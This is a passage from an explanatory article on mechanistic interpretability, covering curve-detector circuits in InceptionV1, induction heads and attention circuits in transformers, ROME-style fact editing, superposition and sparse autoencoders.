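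The ten neurons also left gaps between their orientations. Neurons that respond to two different curves filled some of these gaps. Gorton (2024) later found more curve detectors in the gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. These detectors had not been apparent from single neurons.

### How the weights build a curve detector

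The circuit runs through the first five layers:

1. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle.
2. The second combines them into more selective edge detectors. Lines at right angles to the edge inhibit these neurons.
3. The third contains detectors for lines and small curves.
4. The fourth contains early curve detectors. They also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180°, an effect that *Curve Detectors* calls an echo.
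5. The fifth contains the ten curve detectors, which have no echoes.

The positive weights follow the shape that the later neuron detects. If the neuron detects an arch, for example, the grid connecting it to the early detector for the same arch has an arch of positive weights, surrounded by zeros and small negative values. The early detector covers a smaller area, so the later neuron in effect responds to a short piece of the curve at each point along its length. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at the same points.

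The negative weights may be how the echoes disappear in the fifth layer. As a simplified example, suppose a curve activates the early detector for its own orientation at 1 and the detector for the opposite orientation at 0.2, as an echo. If a later neuron has a weight of +1 on the first detector and −1 on the second, this curve gives it a total of 0.8. The reversed curve gives it −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero.

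Lines that cross the curve inhibit edge detectors in the second layer, but short lines at right angles to a curve slightly excite the finished curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* lists several possible reasons, though the researchers didn't settle on one. One is that many real curves, such as wheels and clock faces, have lines like this. Another is that the effect is a by-product of a convenient way to build the detector.

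The same arrangement of weights appears in each of the ten neurons, rotated to match its orientation. Convolution copies a neuron across positions but not across angles, so training had to produce the rotated versions separately. This symmetry makes the circuit much easier to understand, because anyone who has worked out one neuron has largely worked out the others. Rohin Shah, who summarised the series in his Alignment Newsletter, estimated that it reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

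### Writing the weights by hand

If the explanation is right, a person should be able to use it to build a curve detector without training the network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that they did this. Olah built the first version. According to Shah, Olah chose the weights without looking at those of the original, and the result had around 50,000 parameters. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers.

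The researchers compared the two sets of neurons by showing both networks drawings of curves with many radii and orientations. The hand-written neurons responded in roughly the same way as the trained ones. Shah adds that the hand-written neurons worked less well with colours and textures.

Writing the weights by hand is a harder test than describing a circuit after the fact, since a mistaken account would probably have produced a network that failed to detect curves. The result shows that lines, early curves and a rotated pattern of weights are enough to detect a clean curve, but not that InceptionV1 uses nothing else. Olah and colleagues say the trained neurons also have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and some of these may make the trained neurons more robust in photographs. The match on drawings also doesn't show how well the rest of InceptionV1 would classify photographs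 if it relied on the hand-written neurons.

### Cars and dog heads

Deeper in the network, a neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. Its three largest incoming weights come from neurons that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. The weights are higher for windows in the upper part of the grid and for wheels in the lower part, so a picture of a car with its wheels on the roof should activate the neuron less than a picture of an ordinary car.

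In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, an example of what Olah and colleagues named superposition. They also describe a neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, with no way to consider them one at a time.

Another circuit recognises dog heads. Over three layers, it has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The researchers were surprised that gradient descent found this method, because a network could have managed with a rougher one that checks for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. In a direct test described in Olah's slides, the researchers removed a neuron for heads and necks facing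 right, and the network misclassified animals that faced right.

*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract on vision, argues that such accounts focus too much on parts that add up to a whole, noting that about half the weights in a typical network are negative. This objection applies more to the car detector than to the curve and dog circuits, where inhibition already has a clear role.

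### Choosing circuits automatically

Researchers chose all these examples by hand. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) replaces this step with a program. The program runs the network on a set of images and scores pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Each score is the earlier neuron's activation times the rate at which the later neuron's activation changes with it. The program then searches for a group of neurons with high scores between them.

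Given 100 photographs of cars, it found the car detector and its wheel, window and body neurons. It also found other car neurons in all three layers it examined. The hand-made account had correctly identified some parts of the mechanism but missed others.

A second test was less favourable to reading weights alone. Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 on images that each combined two concepts, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, then tried to remove one concept by cutting circuits. Cutting the circuits that their program found greatly reduced accuracy on images containing that concept. Cutting circuits chosen by the size of their weights, or at random, had almost no effect. Even a large weight has no effect on an image if the neuron it comes from is inactive. The *Distill* researchers also studied what each neuron responded to, so this result counts against a simpler method than theirs,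 but it does show that they needed the activations as well as the weights.

Automatic methods also suggest that circuits can be fairly small. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a search through AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, for the connections behind each of its 1,000 categories. For the median category, 5% of the connections were enough for a circuit to reach 85% of the full network's score on a test of how well the circuit could replace the full network. But AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, so even 5% is far more than anyone could read by hand.

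Nobody has read the whole of InceptionV1. In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. He added that no one understood any non-trivial neural network. InceptionV1 has only about seven million parameters, and the hand-written curve circuit has less than 1% as many.

### Do the same circuits form in other networks?

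*Zoom In* offered little evidence for the third claim. Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four image networks with different designs. They had also seen a few simple features form in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. Similar activity does not establish the claim, because detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies would often be active on the same photographs. A proper test would identify the same features in several layers of many networks and then compare the weights connecting those features.

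In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah made a much stronger claim than any in the published comparisons. He said that the same features and circuits form even in networks with different designs and training data, and that these networks are "literally learning the same weights".

Later work supports the claim for some features. In 2023 Amil Dravid and colleagues found neurons with matching responses in image networks that differed in design, task and type of training, including both classifiers and generators. But matching responses don't show that the weights behind them match.

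The evidence on circuits is more mixed. Also in 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on a class of problems that includes modular addition. They reported that the networks all used the same general kind of algorithm but differed in which versions of it they learned and in what order. The models of the fly's visual system differed even more, although they all had the same wiring and task.

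## How are the weights of a language model read?

In an image network such as InceptionV1, a weight joins two neurons, so anyone who knows what both neurons respond to can begin to interpret it. The weights of a transformer mostly connect a neuron or an attention head to the residual stream, and the individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning. Rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting every matrix to match would change nearly every weight but leave the model's outputs the same. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply matrices together so that the result doesn't depend on the stream's coordinates.

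### Virtual weights

Suppose the stream has only three numbers. An early neuron has the output weights (2, 0, 1), and a neuron many layers later has the input weights (0.5, 3, 1). Each unit of activation in the early neuron adds (2, 0, 1) to the stream, which changes the later neuron's total by 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2. This 2 is the virtual weight between the two neurons. For two whole layers, the virtual weights form a matrix

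W_virtual = W_in W_out

where W_out holds the output weights of the earlier layer and W_in the input weights of the later one. Rotating the stream changes both matrices but not their product.

The expanded weights of InceptionV1 skip over ReLUs, but the stream contains none, so a virtual weight gives the early neuron's direct effect on the later neuron exactly, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The virtual weight leaves out the early neuron's indirect effects through the layers in between.

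An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Their outputs have to overlap, and some virtual weights are probably only by-products of this overlap (later work calls them interference weights). Elhage and colleagues also noticed neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights. These neurons may erase information to free up space in the stream.

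### Two circuits in one attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. If xᵢ is the stream at the position that receives information and xⱼ is the stream at an earlier position, the attention score between them is

(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The query and key matrices affect the model only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K. Elhage and colleagues call this the query-key (QK) circuit, and it determines where the head attends. What the head then adds at position i is

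Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

summed over all positions j, where Aᵢⱼ is the proportion of attention that goes to position j. The product W_O W_V is the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head copies. The two circuits can be studied separately, because the effect of a given position depends on the QK circuit only through the single number Aᵢⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues tried this on very small transformers without MLP layers. In such a model, the products can relate tokens directly to tokens. Let W_E be the embedding matrix and W_U the final matrix, which produces the scores. A model with no layers is just W_U W_E, a table of which token tends to follow which, and it would give "Obama" a high score after "Barack". For a head in a one-layer model, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. W_U W_O W_V W_E shows how attending to a token changes the score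 of every possible next token.

The largest entries of these tables show patterns such as "keep … in mind", where the head is at "in", attends to "keep" and raises the score of "mind". They also explain a systematic error that would look strange from outside the model. The same head can also produce "keep … at bay", so both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Because "keep" has the same effect whether the head is at "in" or "at", the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

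In one model, 10 of the 12 heads had OV circuits that copied, meaning that attending to a token generally raised the score of that token or similar ones. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database, because the method is understood but the contents are too large for anyone to remember.

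### Induction heads

In a model with two layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The small models use this to form what Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head raises the score of B.

The sequence A B C A shows how an induction head works. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there into a separate part of the residual stream. The position of B then holds both B and the A that came before it. In the second layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token, the second A, and its keys from the copied previous tokens. The query matches the key at B, and the head's OV circuit copies B.

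Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and everything else gives 0. After softmax, the final A divides its attention as follows:

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.7% |

The link between the two heads is a virtual weight. If the previous-token head has the OV circuit W_O¹ W_V¹, the matrix that compares the current token with the recorded predecessor is

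W_Qᵀ W_K W_O¹ W_V¹

and for an induction head it should give high scores when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues checked this with eigenvalues, which for this purpose show whether a matrix tends to match tokens with themselves. The values were strongly positive for all the induction heads, in both the matching and the copying circuits. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where no ordinary knowledge of language could help.

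Their first diagram of the connections between heads made the model look too simple because of a bug in their software. The corrected version still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) adds that a match can be partial. In the example above, a match score of 1 instead of 5 would give B only 48% of the attention and spread the rest over the other tokens. An induction head with moderate weights can therefore combine evidence from exact and looser matches, much as older statistical language models did.

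### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to find out when induction heads form. They also measured in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. Their measure was how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

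Induction heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The overall loss curve also had a visible bump then. On the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" after an earlier mention. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

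One-layer models showed none of this, as expected if the change requires two heads working together. Olsson and colleagues then made induction possible in a single layer by letting each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before:

kⱼ := s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models did so earlier than before. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads took away almost all in-context learning.

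Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but they had no ablations for their largest models and only 15 saved copies of each from training. They acknowledged that, during the period when induction heads formed, the models might have learned a more general skill, such as combining layers, that made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

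### Copying and learning from examples

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads also produce this ability. Their main alternative was function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted the average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more likely.

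In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did. Some heads scored high on both measures. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters harmed accuracy about as little as removing random heads. However, the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used depended more on induction heads in most of the larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three further models, although induction heads still contributed to few-shot accuracy, especially in models that gained layers during training or reused the same layers.

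An earlier experiment by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova seems to conflict with this. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), removing a small share of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that such results come mainly from heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. They also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so it remained possible that a model must learn to copy first.

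Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters while ignoring the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued random repeated sequences only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one that ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random.

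The model still learned tasks that copying can't solve, such as answering "Egypt" with "Cairo" after the examples "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing". Across 34 such tasks, its accuracy averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples, the averages were 22.1% and 15.1%, respectively. The sudden change did not occur in this model, and only one of its 128 heads ever became a strong matcher, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and the largest model in the study had only 2.8 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently. But it is fairly clear that the sudden change is mostly a change in copying, and that at least some learning from examples doesn't depend on it.

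These circuits also vary in when they form and which heads they contain. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten saved copies of each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Induction heads appeared within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, but in one model, OLMo, Xu first detected them at 23 billion tokens, well after the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. Of all the heads found in the early or final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads faded and others joined later, so a circuit can keep its function while its heads change.

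Induction heads can probably form without a sudden supply of special training texts. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the texts that contribute most to them are spread evenly through training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, on a simplified task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. The number of induction heads depends on what else the model can use for copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads in one test, while similar models with a separate copying component had four.

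### MLP layers as key-value memories

Attention heads hold only about a third of the parameters in a standard transformer. The MLP layers hold the rest, and Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had made little progress with those. Mor Geva and colleagues had proposed a way to read them in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Leaving out biases, they wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

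output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the stream at one position, kᵢ is the list of neuron i's input weights, and vᵢ is the list of its output weights. Geva and colleagues call kᵢ a key, which the stream has to match, and vᵢ a value, which the neuron then returns. In these terms, a layer with 2,048 neurons is a memory with 2,048 entries, and it usually returns a mixture of many of them.

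This formula rewrites the same multiplication, so it holds for any MLP layer, even one with random weights. The substantive claim is that people can interpret the keys and values. Geva and colleagues had people read the texts that activated particular neurons most, and these readers usually found recognisable patterns. In lower layers the patterns were often shared words, and in higher layers they were more often shared topics. The values predicted the next word much better than chance only in the higher layers, and even there most of their predictions didn't match the word that came next.

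### Reading output weights as words

Multiplying a neuron's output weights v by the final matrix W_U shows which tokens the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. Suppose v is (0.5, −1, 2), and W_U has the rows (2, 0, 1) for "cat", (1, 1, 1) for "dog" and (0, 3, 0) for "the". The products are

- cat: 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0 + 2 × 1 = 3
- dog: 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 2 × 1 = 1.5
- the: 0.5 × 0 + (−1) × 3 + 2 × 0 = −3

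With an activation of 2, the neuron adds 6 to the score of "cat" and 3 to that of "dog", and subtracts 6 from that of "the". Researchers sort the whole vocabulary by the neuron's effect on each score and examine the top and bottom of the list. Both ends matter for gated neurons because their activations can be negative.

In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found a neuron whose output weights strongly promote the word "an". For a neuron in the last MLP layer, the list of words that its output weights promote or suppress shows its whole effect on the scores, again leaving aside normalisation. In earlier layers, the list shows only the direct effect. A neuron there may mainly supply information to later heads and neurons, so its list may look like nonsense even if the neuron does something simple. The input weights of a neuron in the first block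 can also be read as words, by multiplying them with W_E, but deeper in the model most of a neuron's input comes from other layers.

### Rewriting one fact

If the key-value view is right, changing one entry in the memory should change a fact the model has stored. Kevin Meng and colleagues tested this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

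Researchers have used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the vectors representing the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time and measured how much the probability of "Paris" recovered. Restoring the outputs of the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had a particularly strong effect.

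ROME changes the matrix W of output weights in one of these layers. It treats the whole matrix as a memory, so the key k is now the list of all the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject, and the value is what the layer writes in response. Before the edit, the layer writes Wk. A short run of gradient descent finds a vector v that would make the model give the new answer if the layer wrote v instead. In its simplest form, which *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) sets out, the edit is

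W_new = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. Suppose the old matrix W returns its input unchanged, k is (1, 2) and v is (3, 1). The difference v − Wk is (2, −1) and k · k is 5, so ROME adds the matrix with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4). When the input is k, this adds 0.4 + 1.6 = 2 to the first output and −0.2 − 0.8 = −1 to the second, which changes the output from (1, 2) to (3, 1).

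Like the rank-1 updates in fine-tuning, this one can only add multiples of a single vector, here (2, −1). It does so whenever another key k′ overlaps with k:

change in output for k′ = (v − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

The key (2, −1) is at right angles to k, so its output stays the same. The key (1, 1) overlaps with k, so its output receives 60% of the change, even if it has nothing to do with the edited fact. The original version of ROME reduces this problem by using statistics on which keys are common in ordinary text and choosing the update that changes their outputs least.

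Using ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues could usually change the answer to a question about a fact, even when they reworded the question. Most answers about similar subjects stayed the same. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and listed several limits. ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. An edited model also invents plausible details that are probably false.

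### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing results with the success of edits for individual facts. The tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, and the choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did.

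This is less surprising given that gradient descent chooses v based on its effect on the model's final answer, so ROME needs only a layer whose output can still influence that answer. The new vector may override a fact stored elsewhere instead of replacing it. A person can use ROME without knowing what any weight in W means. Writing curve detectors by hand was a stronger test, because Olah had to rely on an explanation of what each weight does.

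Every edit also slightly changes the output for all overlapping keys, and these side effects accumulate. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues made long series of edits with ROME and a related method. The models gradually lost earlier edits, along with other abilities, and later broke down suddenly. Separately, Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing a fact often failed to update other facts that depend on it. For example, an edit might give a person a new sibling without adding that sibling to their parents' children.

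### Weight editing in 2026

Later methods are designed to make many edits with less damage. MEMIT, also by Meng and colleagues, can insert thousands of facts in one pass. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that the keys of protected facts don't use. In the small example, if the key (1, 1) is protected, the update can depend only on the difference between the two inputs. The added matrix then has the rows (−2, 2) and (1, −1). It still makes the required change for (1, 2) and leaves the output for (1, 1) alone, but it changes the output for (2, −1), which the first edit didn't affect, by (−6, 3). A real layer has thousands of dimensions and therefore more room for edits, but only the outputs for protected facts are guaranteed to stay the same.

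*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways to change a model's knowledge: storing corrections outside the model, training a second network to predict weight changes, and finding and editing the relevant weights directly, as ROME does. According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), part of the appeal of direct editing is that it uses a formula to avoid most of the computation needed in ordinary training, which has to cover a lot of other knowledge to insert a fact and preserve everything else.

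Direct editing remains a major approach, according to *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026). *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that edits still usually target the output weights of MLP layers, now mainly in early blocks. Researchers generally judge an edit by the criteria that *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists: it should change only the intended fact, touch few parameters, hold when the question is reworded, and leave the model's general quality intact. Newer methods have reduced side effects, but *Capacity Allocation at the Source* still treats interference between edits, and between edits and unrelated knowledge, as a problem. It tries to limit this interference by making each edit change fewer numbers in the layer's output.

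## Why do single neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs?

A neuron's weights are easiest to interpret when the neuron has only one job, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 is also polysemantic.

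The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. The directions that represent these features overlap, so each neuron helps represent many features. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles.

### Five features in two dimensions

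Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to draw. Their network takes a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list Wx, and tries to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is an arrow that represents one feature in the smaller space. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j shows how much an active feature j adds to the output for feature i. If all the arrows have length 1, this entry is the cosine of the angle between arrows i and j.

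Suppose five features share two dimensions, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and overlap by 0.309. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. Setting every bias to −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours. The outputs are then:

| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
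| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |

When only feature 1 is active, its total is 1 − 0.309 = 0.69. The totals for the other features are zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs zero for them. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each lowers the other's total to 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so the ReLU outputs zero for both. Feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive but receives 0.309 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.31.

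Training partly offsets the bias by lengthening the arrows. With arrows of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a single active feature comes out as 0.99, but features 1 and 3 still cancel each other when both are active.

The pentagon is worthwhile when features are rarely active together. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output the average value for the other three. Suppose each feature is active independently of the others and has the value 1 when active. If each is active 5% of the time, the average squared error is about 0.04 for the pentagon and 0.14 for the alternative. If each is active half the time, the errors are about 1.47 and 0.75. The alternative becomes better once each feature is active a little more than a quarter of the time. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five equally important features that were each active 5% of the time,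 the best solution was a regular pentagon.

The ReLU is essential. Without it and the bias, a single active feature would also produce outputs of 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809 for the other four features, a total squared error of 1.5. In a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

Larger toy networks behaved similarly. A network with five dimensions and 20 features of decreasing importance kept only the five most important features if all 20 were always active. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions.

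### From shared directions to shared neurons

The compressed list in this model has no ReLU of its own, so, as in the residual stream, its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer. Many neurons then represented a single feature when features were common, but more neurons represented several as features became rarer, and some networks contained both kinds. In another experiment, networks computed the absolute values of their inputs in superposition, so features can share neurons for computation as well as storage.

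The toy models also suggest why the jobs of one neuron seem unrelated. Overlap does the most harm when two features are active together, so training tended to place features at right angles if they often occurred together and to overlap them if they excluded each other. A passage of Korean text is unlikely to also be a web request, so one neuron can help to represent both with little confusion.

This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Polysemantic neurons may also have other causes. When Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at once, the neurons were still polysemantic.

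They explain this with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron detects only the first context, the model predicts the next token perfectly there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron detects either of the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap. In 2026 some researchers also questioned whether superposition is needed to explain the neurons of language models.

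### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers need to find the directions that represent features, and no single neuron will show them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns such directions from the activations of the first, whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

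This list is usually many times longer than x. The decoder then uses it to rebuild x:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, written dᵢ. The decoder multiplies each direction by the activation of its feature and adds the results. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower this loss, averaged over a large number of activation vectors:

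L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

The pentagon shows what the penalty does. Suppose an SAE has the five arrows of length 1 in its dictionary and receives arrow 2 as input. It can rebuild the arrow from feature 2 alone, with an activation of 1, or from features 1 and 3, with activations of 1.62 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first.

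This preference can also lead to a wrong answer. If features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, their arrows add up to 0.62 times arrow 2. The sparsest description of that sum is feature 2 alone, even though feature 2 isn't active. Like the toy network, an SAE relies on features rarely being active together.

The penalty also pushes active features below their true values. For a single feature with a true value of 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss (1 − f)² + 0.1f is lowest at f = 0.95. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

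### How a transcoder differs

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. An SAE receives the activations at one place in a network and tries to reproduce them. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer shows which features the layer wrote to the residual stream, but any path from the layer's input to those features still runs through all its neurons. A transcoder replaces the neurons with features that each have one list of input weights and one list of output weights, so researchers can calculate virtual weights between features as they would between neurons. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used transcoders in 2024 to find circuits in language models.

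A transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the original layer's, so a circuit found in it needs testing in the original model. As with neurons, some virtual weights between features are only interference. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central problem for describing circuits in general rather than only on one particular input.

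### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, trained a one-block transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely.

In one of several tests of interpretability, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak as well as strong activations, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if people only see the texts that activate it most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

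They also had Claude write explanations of features and neurons from examples, then predict activations on new text using only those explanations. The predictions were much better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, and chance was 50%.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed this feature.

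Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations. Its predictions were again more accurate for the features.

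The features covered subjects from famous people to errors in code. Artificially raising a feature's activation often changed the model's answers in the expected way. This is stronger evidence than a good explanation of when a feature is active, because the SAE's training doesn't use information about how features affect the output.

### What the dictionaries leave out

SAEs don't reproduce activations perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with their main SAE's reconstruction, the loss rose 21% as much as when they set the activations to zero. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

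Larger dictionaries help, and the largest one for the small model reduced the 21% to 5.5%. But the remaining error may come from a very large number of rare features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion active features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. About 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Finding all of the model's features this way would probably take far more computation than training the model did.

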